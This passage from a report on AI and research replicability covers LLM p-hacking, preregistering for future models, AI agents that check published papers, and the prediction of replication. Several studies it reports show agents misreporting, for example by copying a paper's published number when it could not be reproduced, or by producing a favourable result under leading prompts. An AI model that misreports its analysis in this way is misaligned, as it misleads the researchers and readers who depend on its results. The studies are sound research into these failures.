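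Like other measurement errors, a systematic labelling error will recur if the replication team reuses the same model and prompt. The finding is more likely to fail to replicate if the team uses human labels or a different model.

Studies that use LLMs as participants have the same weakness. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data-cleaning rule, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check.

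### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration works because the data don't exist when the researcher writes the plan. That protection disappears when an LLM is the measuring instrument, because a researcher can try fifty prompts, find one that gives the result they want, and then preregister it. Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers would give the exact prompt and model version and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, though this depends on their honesty.

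Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a scheme that doesn't. It has four steps:

1. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, with as much trial and error as they like.
2. They preregister the prompt, settings and statistical test, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for a company to release an eligible model.
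4. They run the procedure on the first one, and that is the result they report.

Nobody can tune a prompt to an unreleased model, so a prompting trick that worked on the old model has to work on the new one without adjustment.

Thomas and colleagues tested the scheme on two tasks where the right answer was no effect. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, though presumably none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time. They ran 20 models from four companies in 11 setups with different prompts and settings. A setup counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

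Of 23 successful hacks on the reviews, 17 failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered a test of their scheme in March 2026, then waited for the next eligible model, which was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven setups that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The blocking rate of about 73% understates how well the scheme worked on the diaries. Across all the models that gave usable answers, 24% of setups crossed the 53% line, whether or not they had crossed it before. A setup that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so past success gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is what preregistration should achieve. The remaining 24% reflects how low the line was, since a result from 100 diaries needs to reach 59% to be statistically significant. On the reviews, hacks carried over more often than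 chance would suggest, at 26% compared with a general rate of about 12%.

The scheme has modest drawbacks. A researcher who preregistered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited about two weeks on average for the next model. When Thomas and colleagues planted real effects in the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as the old model did when rerun. Researchers who tried to beat the scheme by preregistering their most successful setup failed at least 60% of the time.

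Repeating a study with another model is a safeguard only where the LLM produces the data. Suppose a researcher has an agent try forty regressions on a public survey and preregisters the one that worked. Another model that runs the same regression on the same survey will get the same answer, so the safeguard has to be new data.

He et al. propose a version of this for randomised experiments, called *Lock Before Reveal*. The agent receives the participants in batches. Before it sees a batch's outcomes, it must fix how it will analyse them, and it can't later change that batch's contribution to the final estimate. It can then use those outcomes only to improve its analysis of later batches. In the experiments with no effect, this cut false positives from 11.1% to 6.8%, about the level of an analysis with no search. It also made confidence intervals 13–17% narrower than with no adjustment, which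 gives honest researchers a reason to use it. But someone other than the researcher would have to control when the outcomes are revealed, so the method can't be used on a dataset that anyone can already download.

### How much searching this adds up to

In the publication model's worked example, m = 3 independent analyses reproduced SCORE's replication rate. The experiment by He and colleagues is the only one here that gives m directly, because all of its effects were zero. Its false-positive rate of 11.1% corresponds to an m of 2.3, and the range across models corresponds to an m between 2.0 and 2.6. Ten rounds of searching therefore produced only slightly more false positives than two independent tests would. The first analyses had a false-positive rate of 7.5%, which corresponds to an m of 1.5.

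That experiment is close to a best case because its data were randomised, the agents could change only the adjustment for background characteristics, and nobody was hoping for an effect. Asher and colleagues' results suggest that analysts' choices have much more room to change the result in observational data, which much of social science uses.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* gives a rough idea of the other extreme. Suppose all three of its hypotheses were false, and aggressive instructions raised the rate of significant results by 34 to 66 percentage points, as much as they raised the rate of positive verdicts. The false-positive rate would then go from 5% to between 39% and 71%, and m would be between 10 and 24. This is an illustration more than an estimate, since the hypotheses may be true and a positive verdict isn't the same as a significant result.

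The average for a whole literature depends on how many researchers are at each extreme:

| How researchers use AI analysts | Average false-positive rate | Equivalent m |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports the agent's first analysis | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| Everyone lets the agent search, but nobody pushes for a result | 11% | 2.3 |
| One in five pushes hard enough to reach a 50% false-positive rate | 19% | 4 |
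| Half of them do | 31% | 7 |

The shares in the last two rows are guesses. A reasonable range for the average is 1.5 to 7, and the most likely value is about 4 if journals change nothing. The low end is below the 3 in the worked example, so AI analysts could *reduce* specification search if researchers previously searched more than an agent does by default and now accept its first answer. The high end would be much worse than the worked example.

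Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to where in this range real researchers will be, because they give the agent one instruction and let it finish. A researcher at work looks at a result, asks for another control variable, raises doubts about the outliers, and stops when the answer looks right. Each request is reasonable, so the agent has no reason to refuse, and the researcher selects the result. Single-prompt experiments miss this kind of search, which may be the most common kind.

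Other differences suggest the opposite. Real authors have reputations to protect and colleagues who might ask for the code. Many have preregistered their main test. They also know their subject, and may reject a significant result that makes no sense, where an agent would report it. Few would give an agent instructions as blunt as those of the most aggressive persona. The A/B-testing users who did ask for favourable windows worked in business, where nobody would try to replicate their findings.

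Researchers' session logs could replace much of this guesswork. If a few hundred authors each shared the complete logs for one published paper, forecasters could count how many analyses came before the reported one, how many of those used a different outcome or sample, and how often the search stopped at the first significant result.

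## Checking published papers with AI

The agents that make it easier to search for a significant result can also check finished papers for mistakes. Whether this raises the replication rate depends on which mistakes they find, how often they raise false alarms, and whether anyone acts on their reports before publication.

### A randomised experiment with the models of 2024

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran the best controlled comparison of people and AI at checking published papers, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven one-day events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to rerun the code of a published social science study, look for errors and suggest two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to do everything through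 ChatGPT, without reading the article, code or data themselves.

| | No AI (33 teams) | Helped by ChatGPT (35 teams) | Led by ChatGPT (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the paper's claim, such as a wrongly built outcome variable. Teams with ChatGPT's help found fewer than half as many of these as teams without it, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The experiment doesn't show why, but people may have relied on ChatGPT's account of the code instead of reading it closely, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that those without AI may also have tried harder. In focus groups, members of the AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had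 sped up their work, but their teams were not measurably faster. The AI-led teams' main weakness was missing real errors, and they showed no sign of reporting more false ones.

The paper came out in 2026, but the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The AI-led teams also worked in a now outdated way, uploading files to a chat window and running ChatGPT's code themselves when ChatGPT couldn't. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what AI can do.

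### What agents could do by 2026

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave similar work to agents that open files, install software and debug code on their own. Their test, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers. A task might be to run a paper's code and report a particular coefficient. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. Much of the gap came from software problems. Codex gave no answer to 18% of the tasks, often because a package was missing or the code pointed to a folder on the author's computer.

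Almost all the tasks used results that people had already reproduced, as did those at the 2024 events. The papers and tasks differ, but an improvement this large is probably mostly real.

Ten of the 221 tasks lacked necessary data or code, so the correct answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether agents still gave that answer when they could read the published paper, and when a leading prompt also told them to try defensible alternatives and pick the results closest to the paper's.

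| What the agent received | Claude Code correct | Codex correct |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| Data, code, the paper and a leading prompt | 70% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the leading prompt makes agents worse at detecting failures. The Codex results support this, but Claude Code did slightly better with the prompt than with the paper alone. That seven-point difference is only two answers out of 30, from three runs of each of ten tasks. There is clearer evidence that an agent that can see the published number may copy it when it should report that the number can't be calculated.

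Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had the same problem in early versions of their system, so they hid the results from the agent that redoes the analysis. One LLM extracts a description of the methods, without the findings, and makes blank copies of the results tables. The agent, which has never seen the paper or the original code, then writes the analysis and fills in the tables. A script compares them with the published tables cell by cell.

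The test used 48 economics and political science papers whose results people had already reproduced with the original code. The three best agents got the sign of a coefficient right 85–91% of the time. The best agent's estimates were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published value for more than 80% of coefficients. Since the published numbers were reproducible, the remaining mismatches roughly indicate how many false alarms such a checker would raise. Another LLM attributed the mismatches mostly to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, and to a lesser extent to the agents. A journal that saw such a mismatch would have good reason to ask for a clearer methods section, but not to doubt the finding.

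*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered test on 180 studies from SCORE. For each study, Claude Opus 4.7 received the paper, a dataset and the main claim in plain words, but not the original code, and analysed the data five times. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies, reaching the original conclusion in 80% of these but coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in only 24%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a model with downloadable weights, did about as well. Telling the agent to be supportive or sceptical changed the share of close matches by only four percentage points.

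For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the agent with the human analysts from SCORE's robustness test. The agent agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the humans in 83%. This may make the agent a worse checker, since it disputed about four conclusions and the humans disputed about 14. Its estimates also correlated much more strongly with the original ones (0.46) than the humans' did (0.11). Holtdirk and colleagues warn that their instructions may have kept the agent close to the paper. But removing the methods section, or providing only the abstract, made almost no difference, so the agent wasn't simply following the methods described in the paper.

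These figures also imply that the agent agreed with the original conclusion in only about two thirds of the other 87 studies. For more of these studies than of the others, the only available data came from a later replication. An agent given new data is partly testing replicability, and SCORE's own replications would lead one to expect lower agreement in that case.

### What 3,460 flagged articles amount to

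The largest check so far is the one by Schwartz and colleagues, who collected every available package of data and code since 2000 from the five leading general-interest economics journals. For each of the 4,452 packages, their workflow does the following:

1. It reruns the original calculations and compares the output with the published numbers.
2. It tests how sensitive the results are, for example by removing small amounts of data.
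3. It looks for faster or more accurate ways to do the same calculations.
4. It suggests further analyses that fit the article's goals and assumptions.

The first step produced the most important result here, finding discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). The third step made at least one calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles, and the fourth produced an extension for 923.

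One wrong number is enough to flag an article. The papers that Kohler and colleagues studied had an average of 296 numbers in their tables. If one number in 200 were wrong, and errors fell at random, 77% of papers with that many numbers would contain at least one error. The count of flagged articles therefore fits a literature in which 99.5% of the numbers are right. It would also fit one with many serious mistakes, because a slip in the third decimal place of an appendix table counts the same as a wrong main result.

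The sensitivity test needs similar care. In 963 of the 1,908 articles that Schwartz and colleagues tested, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Percentage changes are misleading when an estimate is close to zero. In the puzzle study, removing one goal writer who lasted five minutes longer than the group's average would change the estimated effect by about 0.08 minutes. That is 4% of an effect of two minutes, but more than 800% of an effect of 0.01 minutes. In the second case, the conclusion would still be that goal writing does almost nothing. Articles also report many estimates, and an article is counted among the 963 even if only one of its estimates is that sensitive.

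Better evidence on severity in the same journals comes from a check that *The Economist* carried out with Refine, a company that verifies research (quoted in Cowen, 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). Refine picked 100 papers at random from those the top five journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a person looked over the serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Many of the other problems concerned interpretation or mismatches between the text and the tables. With a sample of 100, the true share of papers with a grave error could be between about 6% and 17%.

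Even if all those grave errors had created false findings, removing them wouldn't raise the replication rate much. In the version of the publication model that matches SCORE's 49%, a field has 80 true positive findings and 71 false ones. If a tenth of the findings are false because of a grave error, and a perfect check removes all 15 of them, the replication rate rises to 54%. Most of the false findings in that model result from luck and specification search, and may have no errors in their code.

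Severe errors appear to be far more common in papers written entirely by AI. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an AI verifier check the 1,000 economics papers their project generated, and it found a severe error in 842. This result isn't directly comparable to the Refine figure, because the two checks used different methods and the AI papers had not been peer reviewed. But if papers like these reached journals in large numbers, there would be many more false findings for the same check to remove.

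### Sixty thousand reanalyses of finance papers

A rerun can't show whether a result depends on a convenient choice of method. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026) tested this for 324 finance and accounting papers. A *multiverse analysis* estimates the same effect under every combination of a set of reasonable choices.

Each paper reuses one of 13 natural experiments, events that affected some firms or investors and not others, much as a real experiment would. For example, US regulators changed the rules on short-selling for a random group of stocks in 2005, and researchers have since used the change to study outcomes from share prices to corporate investment. Reusing an event raises the same worry as measuring five outcomes in the puzzle study, because some outcomes will differ between the two groups by chance.

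The analysis of each paper runs like this:

1. An agent looks for the authors' data and code. If it doesn't find both, it rebuilds the dataset from financial databases and public sources.
2. It estimates the paper's main result. If the estimate is well off, a second agent looks for errors, but may not hunt for an analysis that comes closer to the published number.
3. An agent lists every choice that could affect the result. The median paper has 26 such choices, with 215 options among them.
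4. Another agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It then combines the valid and questionable options for the four to eight most important choices, which gives a median of 192 analyses per paper. It also fixes the significance test before anyone has seen how the alternatives turn out.
5. An agent runs all the analyses, and a different one audits the code.

The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates that claimed an effect in a particular direction. On average, 68% of the alternative analyses had the same sign as the published estimate, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10.

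Neither figure measures how much published finance research is wrong. The agents reproduced 15 of 18 estimates (83%) when Gao and Xiao had the original authors' data or code, and 39% when they had neither. Most of the failures therefore probably reflect the difficulty of rebuilding someone else's dataset, although authors who share their materials may also be more careful. In 87% of the failures where Gao and Xiao could compare sample sizes, the agents' sample size differed from the published one by more than 1%. Human analysts in SCORE had the same difficulty when they had to reconstruct data.

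The 25% is harder to interpret because, as Gao and Xiao point out, a real effect can lose significance when an alternative method adds noise, and about a quarter of the options their agents rated were questionable. In the 16 papers that had claimed no effect, an average of 7% of the analyses were significant in the direction of the original estimate. The claimed effects did better, but by less than one would hope.

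Support for the claims also fell gradually as the agents changed more of the authors' analysis choices. Among the claims that the agents had reproduced, 81% passed the new significance test under the paper's own specification. With one choice changed, an average of 64% of analyses supported the claim, and with three or more changed, 47% did. In 16% of the papers, a single choice was enough to decide the result. Authors did not mention 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the papers' claims.

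The agents made many mistakes too. The first audit of their code for the alternative analyses found at least one serious problem for 186 of the 324 papers, and a critical one for 49. Later rounds fixed all the critical problems, but the code for 69 papers still had a serious one. Without these audits, a checker would have blamed the original authors for some of the agents' errors.

### How often the alarms are false

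An AI checker's *recall* is the share of real errors that it finds, and its *precision* is the share of the errors it flags that are real. Recall has risen quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the first reasoning models caught about 30% of known errors in papers. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July a version of Codex caught 99%. The lowest cost of catching half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

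However, the 99% comes from papers with one error each. Recall falls when a paper has several errors, and most of the papers Refine checked had several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that a model's stated confidence poorly predicts whether a person needs to look at its report.

A checker with high recall can also raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a grave error, and a checker finds 99 of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. An editor has 279 reports to read, and 35% of them are right. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of the 900 instead, 69% of the reports are right. A journal choosing a checker would probably gain more from halving its false alarms than from raising its recall from 90% to 99%.

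The little evidence on the precision of AI robustness checks is discouraging. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes agents that fully reproduced 579 findings from medical papers and then tried other analyses. The agents flagged 55 findings as majorly affected by the change in analysis. Experts reviewed ten of these and decided that nine didn't show that a defensible alternative analysis would change the finding in a way that mattered, while the tenth needed more review. Ten cases are very few, but journal editors would soon stop reading reports that raised false alarms this often.

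AI checkers do better when they look for plain mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker on GPT-5 that looks only for objective errors in machine-learning papers, such as a wrong formula or a table that doesn't add up. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reported errors they reviewed, a precision of 83%. A formula is either right or wrong, but whether an alternative analysis is defensible is often a matter of opinion, and better models won't entirely remove that difference.

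The same checker found an average of 3.8 errors per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the errors were minor. The increase isn't necessarily due to LLMs, because the number of errors per paper would also rise if papers had become longer or more mathematical. These papers also aren't in the social and behavioural sciences, so the trend is at most weak evidence about errors in those fields.

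Finding a flaw may also be harder than confirming one. *The Economist*, in the passage that Cowen quotes, describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University on economic theory papers. Toda found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw, but doesn't yet reliably replace human judgement in finding one. This is more consistent with the 2024 experiment, where the teams working without AI found the most major errors, than with the 99% recall. The kind of error may explain the difference. A verifier that works from a list of known error types should do well on those types, but could still miss a type that isn't on the list.

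### Screening before publication

Rejecting more papers doesn't by itself raise the replication rate. A check has to stop false findings more often than true ones. Starting again from 80 true and 71 false positive findings, different checks would have these effects:

| The check stops... | True findings published | False findings published | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 80 | 71 | 49% |
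| 30% of true and 30% of false findings | 56 | 50 | 49% |
| 10% of true and 30% of false findings | 72 | 50 | 54% |
| 10% of true and 60% of false findings | 72 | 28 | 65% |

Nobody has measured these shares for an AI checker. To do so, researchers would have to run one on papers whose findings other teams have already tried to replicate, such as those in SCORE, and see whether it flags papers that failed to replicate more often than papers that replicated. The checker may do modestly, since in SCORE's tests a paper's reproducibility and robustness were only weakly related to whether it replicated.

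Reanalysis is best at catching results that depend on one unusual analysis choice, and those are only some of the false positives. Suppose that, by chance, the psychologist's goal-writing group contained more patient students than the other group. The gap would show up with almost any exclusion rule or statistical test, so the finding would look robust in a multiverse analysis. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with new students to discover that the result was due to chance.

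Authors could run such checks themselves before they submit. Holtdirk and colleagues capped each run of their agent at $5, so the price is no obstacle. An author who finds a coding error this way will usually fix it, and occasionally abandon the paper. But an author can also keep adjusting a paper until it passes. Holtdirk and colleagues warn of this, and Gao and Xiao add that if referees expect a result to pass every check, authors may report only the checks it passes. Specification search would then continue, with the aim of passing the checks. It would do less damage, because a result that is significant in most of 192 analyses is harder to find than one that is significant in a single analysis.

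Journals can make checks compulsory only if they have the replication materials. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) ran an AI workflow on 92 studies that used instrumental variables, a common method of estimating causal effects. The workflow succeeded from start to finish for 87% of them, and the failures came from incomplete replication materials. SCORE obtained the authors' data for only a quarter of the papers it sought data for, so in many fields requiring authors to share data would help more than a better AI agent.

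Once the materials are available, AI mainly makes the checks affordable. Brodeur and colleagues cite costs of about $365 to reproduce one study for a leading economics journal and about $750 per article for all the work of the American Economic Association's data editors. Few psychology or sociology journals could pay that much for every paper. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a prototype whose reports are meant to start a conversation with the author. The prototype can show that two numbers differ but not why, so the author explains the difference and a reviewer decides whether it matters. This seems a sensible way to use a tool that raises many false alarms.

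Comparing a paper with its preregistered plan may be the most valuable check for replication. Authors often depart from these plans, and they don't always disclose it. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines whether AI could take over this work. Current models are well able to compare two documents, and any departures they find are direct evidence about how many analyses an author tried.

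### Deterrence and corrections

An author who expects an agent to rerun their paper within a week of publication has a reason to be careful. If this led authors to try fewer analyses, it could affect the replication rate more than any error the agent found. In the publication model, the replication rate is 57% when researchers run the equivalent of two independent analyses and 43% when they run four, the most likely number if journals change nothing.

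There is no direct evidence that AI checks have this effect. The threat is also limited because authors decide what goes into a replication package. An agent can find errors in the analysis an author shared, but it can't see the 39 analyses the author deleted. It can run alternative analyses itself, as in the finance study, and show that the reported choice gave an unusually favorable result, but the author can reply, perhaps correctly, that the choice was right on scientific grounds. Deterrence will probably make authors more careful with their code before it makes them search less for favorable results.

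Correcting old papers could raise the forecast rate only indirectly, if researchers stop building on findings that rest on mistakes, so that more of the hypotheses they test are true. This will take time. One person spending a working day on each of the 3,460 flagged economics articles would need about 15 years. The authors would also have to respond, and journals would have to publish the corrections. An automated list of unconfirmed errors might also do harm by casting doubt on sound papers whose authors have retired or moved on.

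### New data as the bottleneck

In 2025, Abel Brodeur and Bruno Barbarioli proposed a "Replication Engine", a system that would make automated checks a routine part of scientific publishing. The idea is attractive now that checks cost so much less. But such a system measures reproducibility and robustness rather than replication as long as it works on the original data, however many papers it covers.

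Briggs argues that this limit will last because AI makes analysis almost free but does much less to cut the cost of collecting new data. If that is right, replications will make up a shrinking share of published research, because AI agents will produce new findings far faster than anyone can test them.

The argument is weakest where new data become available anyway. Briggs makes an exception for regularly repeated surveys, but the exception may be broader. Schwartz and colleagues cite Muravyev (2026), who used an LLM pipeline to rebuild the main result of each of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases. The pipeline then re-estimated 1,005 of those results on data from after the original sample period, covering six times as many papers as SCORE replicated in its whole programme. SCORE used existing data for 40% of its replications, so replicating a large part of social science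 never required recruiting participants.

A finding that was true when published can still fail a test on later data. A pattern in share prices may disappear because investors read the paper and traded on it. Replicators also can't choose the sample size. If only three more years of data exist, a test may have far less than the 90% power that the forecast assumes.

In ReplicatorBench, a test by Nguyen and colleagues (2026), agents had to replicate social science claims by finding new data and testing the same hypothesis. They designed and ran the analyses well but struggled to find the data. Kohler and colleagues point out that the agents could read the original results, so they may have known which answer to aim for. These results support Briggs for now, although agents have been improving quickly at tasks like searching for datasets.

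For experiments, agents can already do part of the work. *Virtuous Machines* (Wehr and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that designed psychology studies, collected data from nearly 300 people online, and wrote up the results. A system like this could take over much of the work that made SCORE slow, such as preparing materials, drafting the plan and writing the analysis code, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of participants.

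That cost is lower than "bottleneck" suggests, at least for studies that can run online. A replication of the puzzle study needs 1,050 people. At 20 minutes each and $12 an hour, their pay comes to $4,200. Detecting a five-percentage-point change in the replication rate would take nearly 1,600 papers in each sample. If 60% of them needed new participants, as in SCORE, participant pay for one sample would total about $4 million, which a large funder could afford. The real costs would be higher, because many experiments need children, patients, managers or whole villages instead of whoever is available online. For those studies, researchers still have to get permission from a school or a hospital and then wait months for the outcomes, and AI has done little to shorten either step.

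## Predicting which findings will replicate

A reliable predictor could estimate in minutes whether a finding will replicate, whereas repeating the study can take years. Researchers could use it today to score random samples of papers from 2021 and 2026 and estimate how much the replication rate has changed. They could also assign the few available replication teams to the findings where a new test would be most informative.

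Choosing which findings to replicate only requires a predictor that ranks them better than chance. Estimating a change in the replication rate is harder, because the predictor's scores have to be right on average, even for papers unlike the ones it was trained on.

### Betting on replications

The oldest method is to ask other researchers, through a survey or a *prediction market*. In a market, traders buy and sell contracts on an outcome. A contract on the invented puzzle study might pay $1 if the new team finds p < 0.05 in the original direction, and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks that result has a 60% chance will buy at 45 cents, which pushes the price up. The price when trading ends is the market's estimate of the probability.

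Small markets often lack sellers, so organisers use a program that always offers a price. A common rule sets the price of a "yes" contract at

2^(y/b) / (2^(y/b) + 2^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far, and b controls how fast the price moves. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, used b = 100 and gave each trader 100 points. Buying 100 "yes" contracts at the start would raise the price from 50% to 67% and cost about 58 points, so traders need some conviction to move a price that far.

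*Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled four projects that had used both prediction markets and surveys. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pooled correlation with the actual outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for survey answers. The markets overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points and the surveys by 12.

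Chandrashekar and colleagues' own project covered 28 classic findings about social behaviour and decision making. The prediction market forecast that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. Prices and outcomes had a correlation of 0.43, but with so few findings the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69. They conclude that predictions should complement replications rather than replace them.

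SCORE tried this on a much larger scale, with two teams collecting human forecasts for 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and markets, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each paper and then combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 replications. Replication Markets classified 73% of them correctly and repliCATS 68%.

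Both teams had an AUC of 0.76, meaning that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had a 76% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. With 37 replications, the true AUC could be as low as 0.6. But The New York Times (2026) reports that SCORE's experts were also right about three quarters of the time on a larger set of 132.

In *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It*, a trader who finished first in six of the ten market rounds describes making these forecasts by skimming 2,578 papers for about two and a half minutes each. Much of what experts know about replicability must therefore be visible on a quick read.

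### What researchers expected SCORE to find

Before asking about individual papers, Gordon and colleagues asked 226 people, mostly academics, to predict SCORE's overall replication rate and its rate for each field and period. This was in August 2019, so the forecasts waited almost seven years for an answer. The average forecast for the overall rate was 49%, almost exactly what SCORE found. The forecasts for individual fields did much worse:

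| Field | Average survey forecast | Market forecast | SCORE result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58% | 57% | 42.5% |
| Political science | 49% | 45% | 52.0% |
| Sociology and criminology | 45% | 44% | 51.1% |
| Marketing and management | 43% | 40% | 47.2% |
| Psychology | 42% | 41% | 49.0% |
| Education | 42% | 39% | 63.1% |

The field that forecasters ranked highest had the lowest replication rate, and one of the two they ranked lowest had the highest. The survey forecasts missed by an average of 9.5 percentage points, whereas predicting 49% for every field would have missed by an average of 4.6.

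But SCORE's results for single fields are too noisy to prove the forecasters wrong. Teams replicated only 24 economics papers, and if the true rate were 58%, a sample of that size would give a result of 42.5% or lower about one time in fifteen. Economists may also have overestimated their own field's replication rate. Participants interested in economics gave it higher forecasts than other participants did, and Gordon and colleagues found no such difference for any other field.

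The forecasters also expected the replication rate to rise from 43% for papers from 2009 and 2010 to 55% for those from 2017 and 2018. Tyner and colleagues found no significant effect of publication year, but with 164 papers they had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise of that size.

The accurate overall forecast for SCORE is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because earlier projects had also found that about half of findings replicate. Repeating the past average worked well because the rate had not changed much. It will work less well for papers written with LLMs if LLMs have changed the rate.

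### Machines that read papers

Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023) describes a neural network that Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi trained on the text of papers that other teams had tried to replicate. On psychology studies, it was right about 75% of the time, which matched expert prediction markets, and it was far cheaper. The network relied on a paper's wording. Uzzi said the numbers, such as sample sizes and significance levels, were "basically uncorrelated with replication".

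SCORE's own systems, however, failed to separate findings that replicated from those that didn't, though they matched the spread of human judgements modestly well (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*). Three teams built the systems, led by Pennsylvania State University, the University of Southern California and the company TwoSix Technologies. The teams designed them to predict what human experts would say about a paper. This may partly explain the failure, because a system that imitates experts imperfectly adds its own errors to theirs.

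*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh et al., 2026) tested whether people and machines would predict replication better together. The machines were artificial traders, which were simple programs, not LLMs. Each trader represented a past paper and bet on new papers that resembled it in 41 features, such as the statistics, the journal and the authors' records. It bought "yes" contracts if its own paper had replicated and "no" contracts if it had failed to. In training, traders that made money produced slightly altered copies of themselves.

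The training set had 402 replication outcomes, 252 of them from psychology. The test used another 30 from SCORE, five from each of six fields. In April 2023, 97 researchers traded on these findings in markets that lasted 12 hours, with $25 to invest in each. All 30 findings had one market with only machines and one with both machines and people, and 15 also had a market with only people.

A *Brier score* makes the three comparable. For each finding, take the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it replicated, 0 if it didn't), square it, and then average over all findings. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25. The published prices give these results, counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction that the finding would replicate:

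| Market | Correct, all 30 findings | Brier score, all 30 | Correct, shared 15 | Brier score, shared 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 17 | 0.249 | 8 | 0.262 |
| Machines and people | 16 | 0.246 | 7 | 0.258 |
| People only | – | – | 9 | 0.244 |

None of the markets predicted replication noticeably better than a coin flip. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the people-only and machine markets, but their own figures contradict this for psychology, where the people-only market was clearly more accurate. A group of online reviewers, one of them using a pseudonym, makes this objection in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026). They also point out that the machine market priced all 30 findings between 61 and 76 cents, predicting that every one would replicate, so it was right only about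 the 17 that did. With five findings per field, differences between the markets could easily be due to chance.

### The best test of recent systems

The markets with artificial traders are too old to show what current AI can do. A better test is the public competition that the Center for Open Science ran in 2025 and 2026. Teams had to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate, using any automated method, including LLMs and agents. They received the text of the claim, some details about the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value.

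| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams whose best entry beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Actual replication rate | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) found that every team in the first round would have done better by answering 50% each time. According to the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. By the second round, the teams could train on the first round's outcomes and had better AI models available, and it isn't clear which mattered more.

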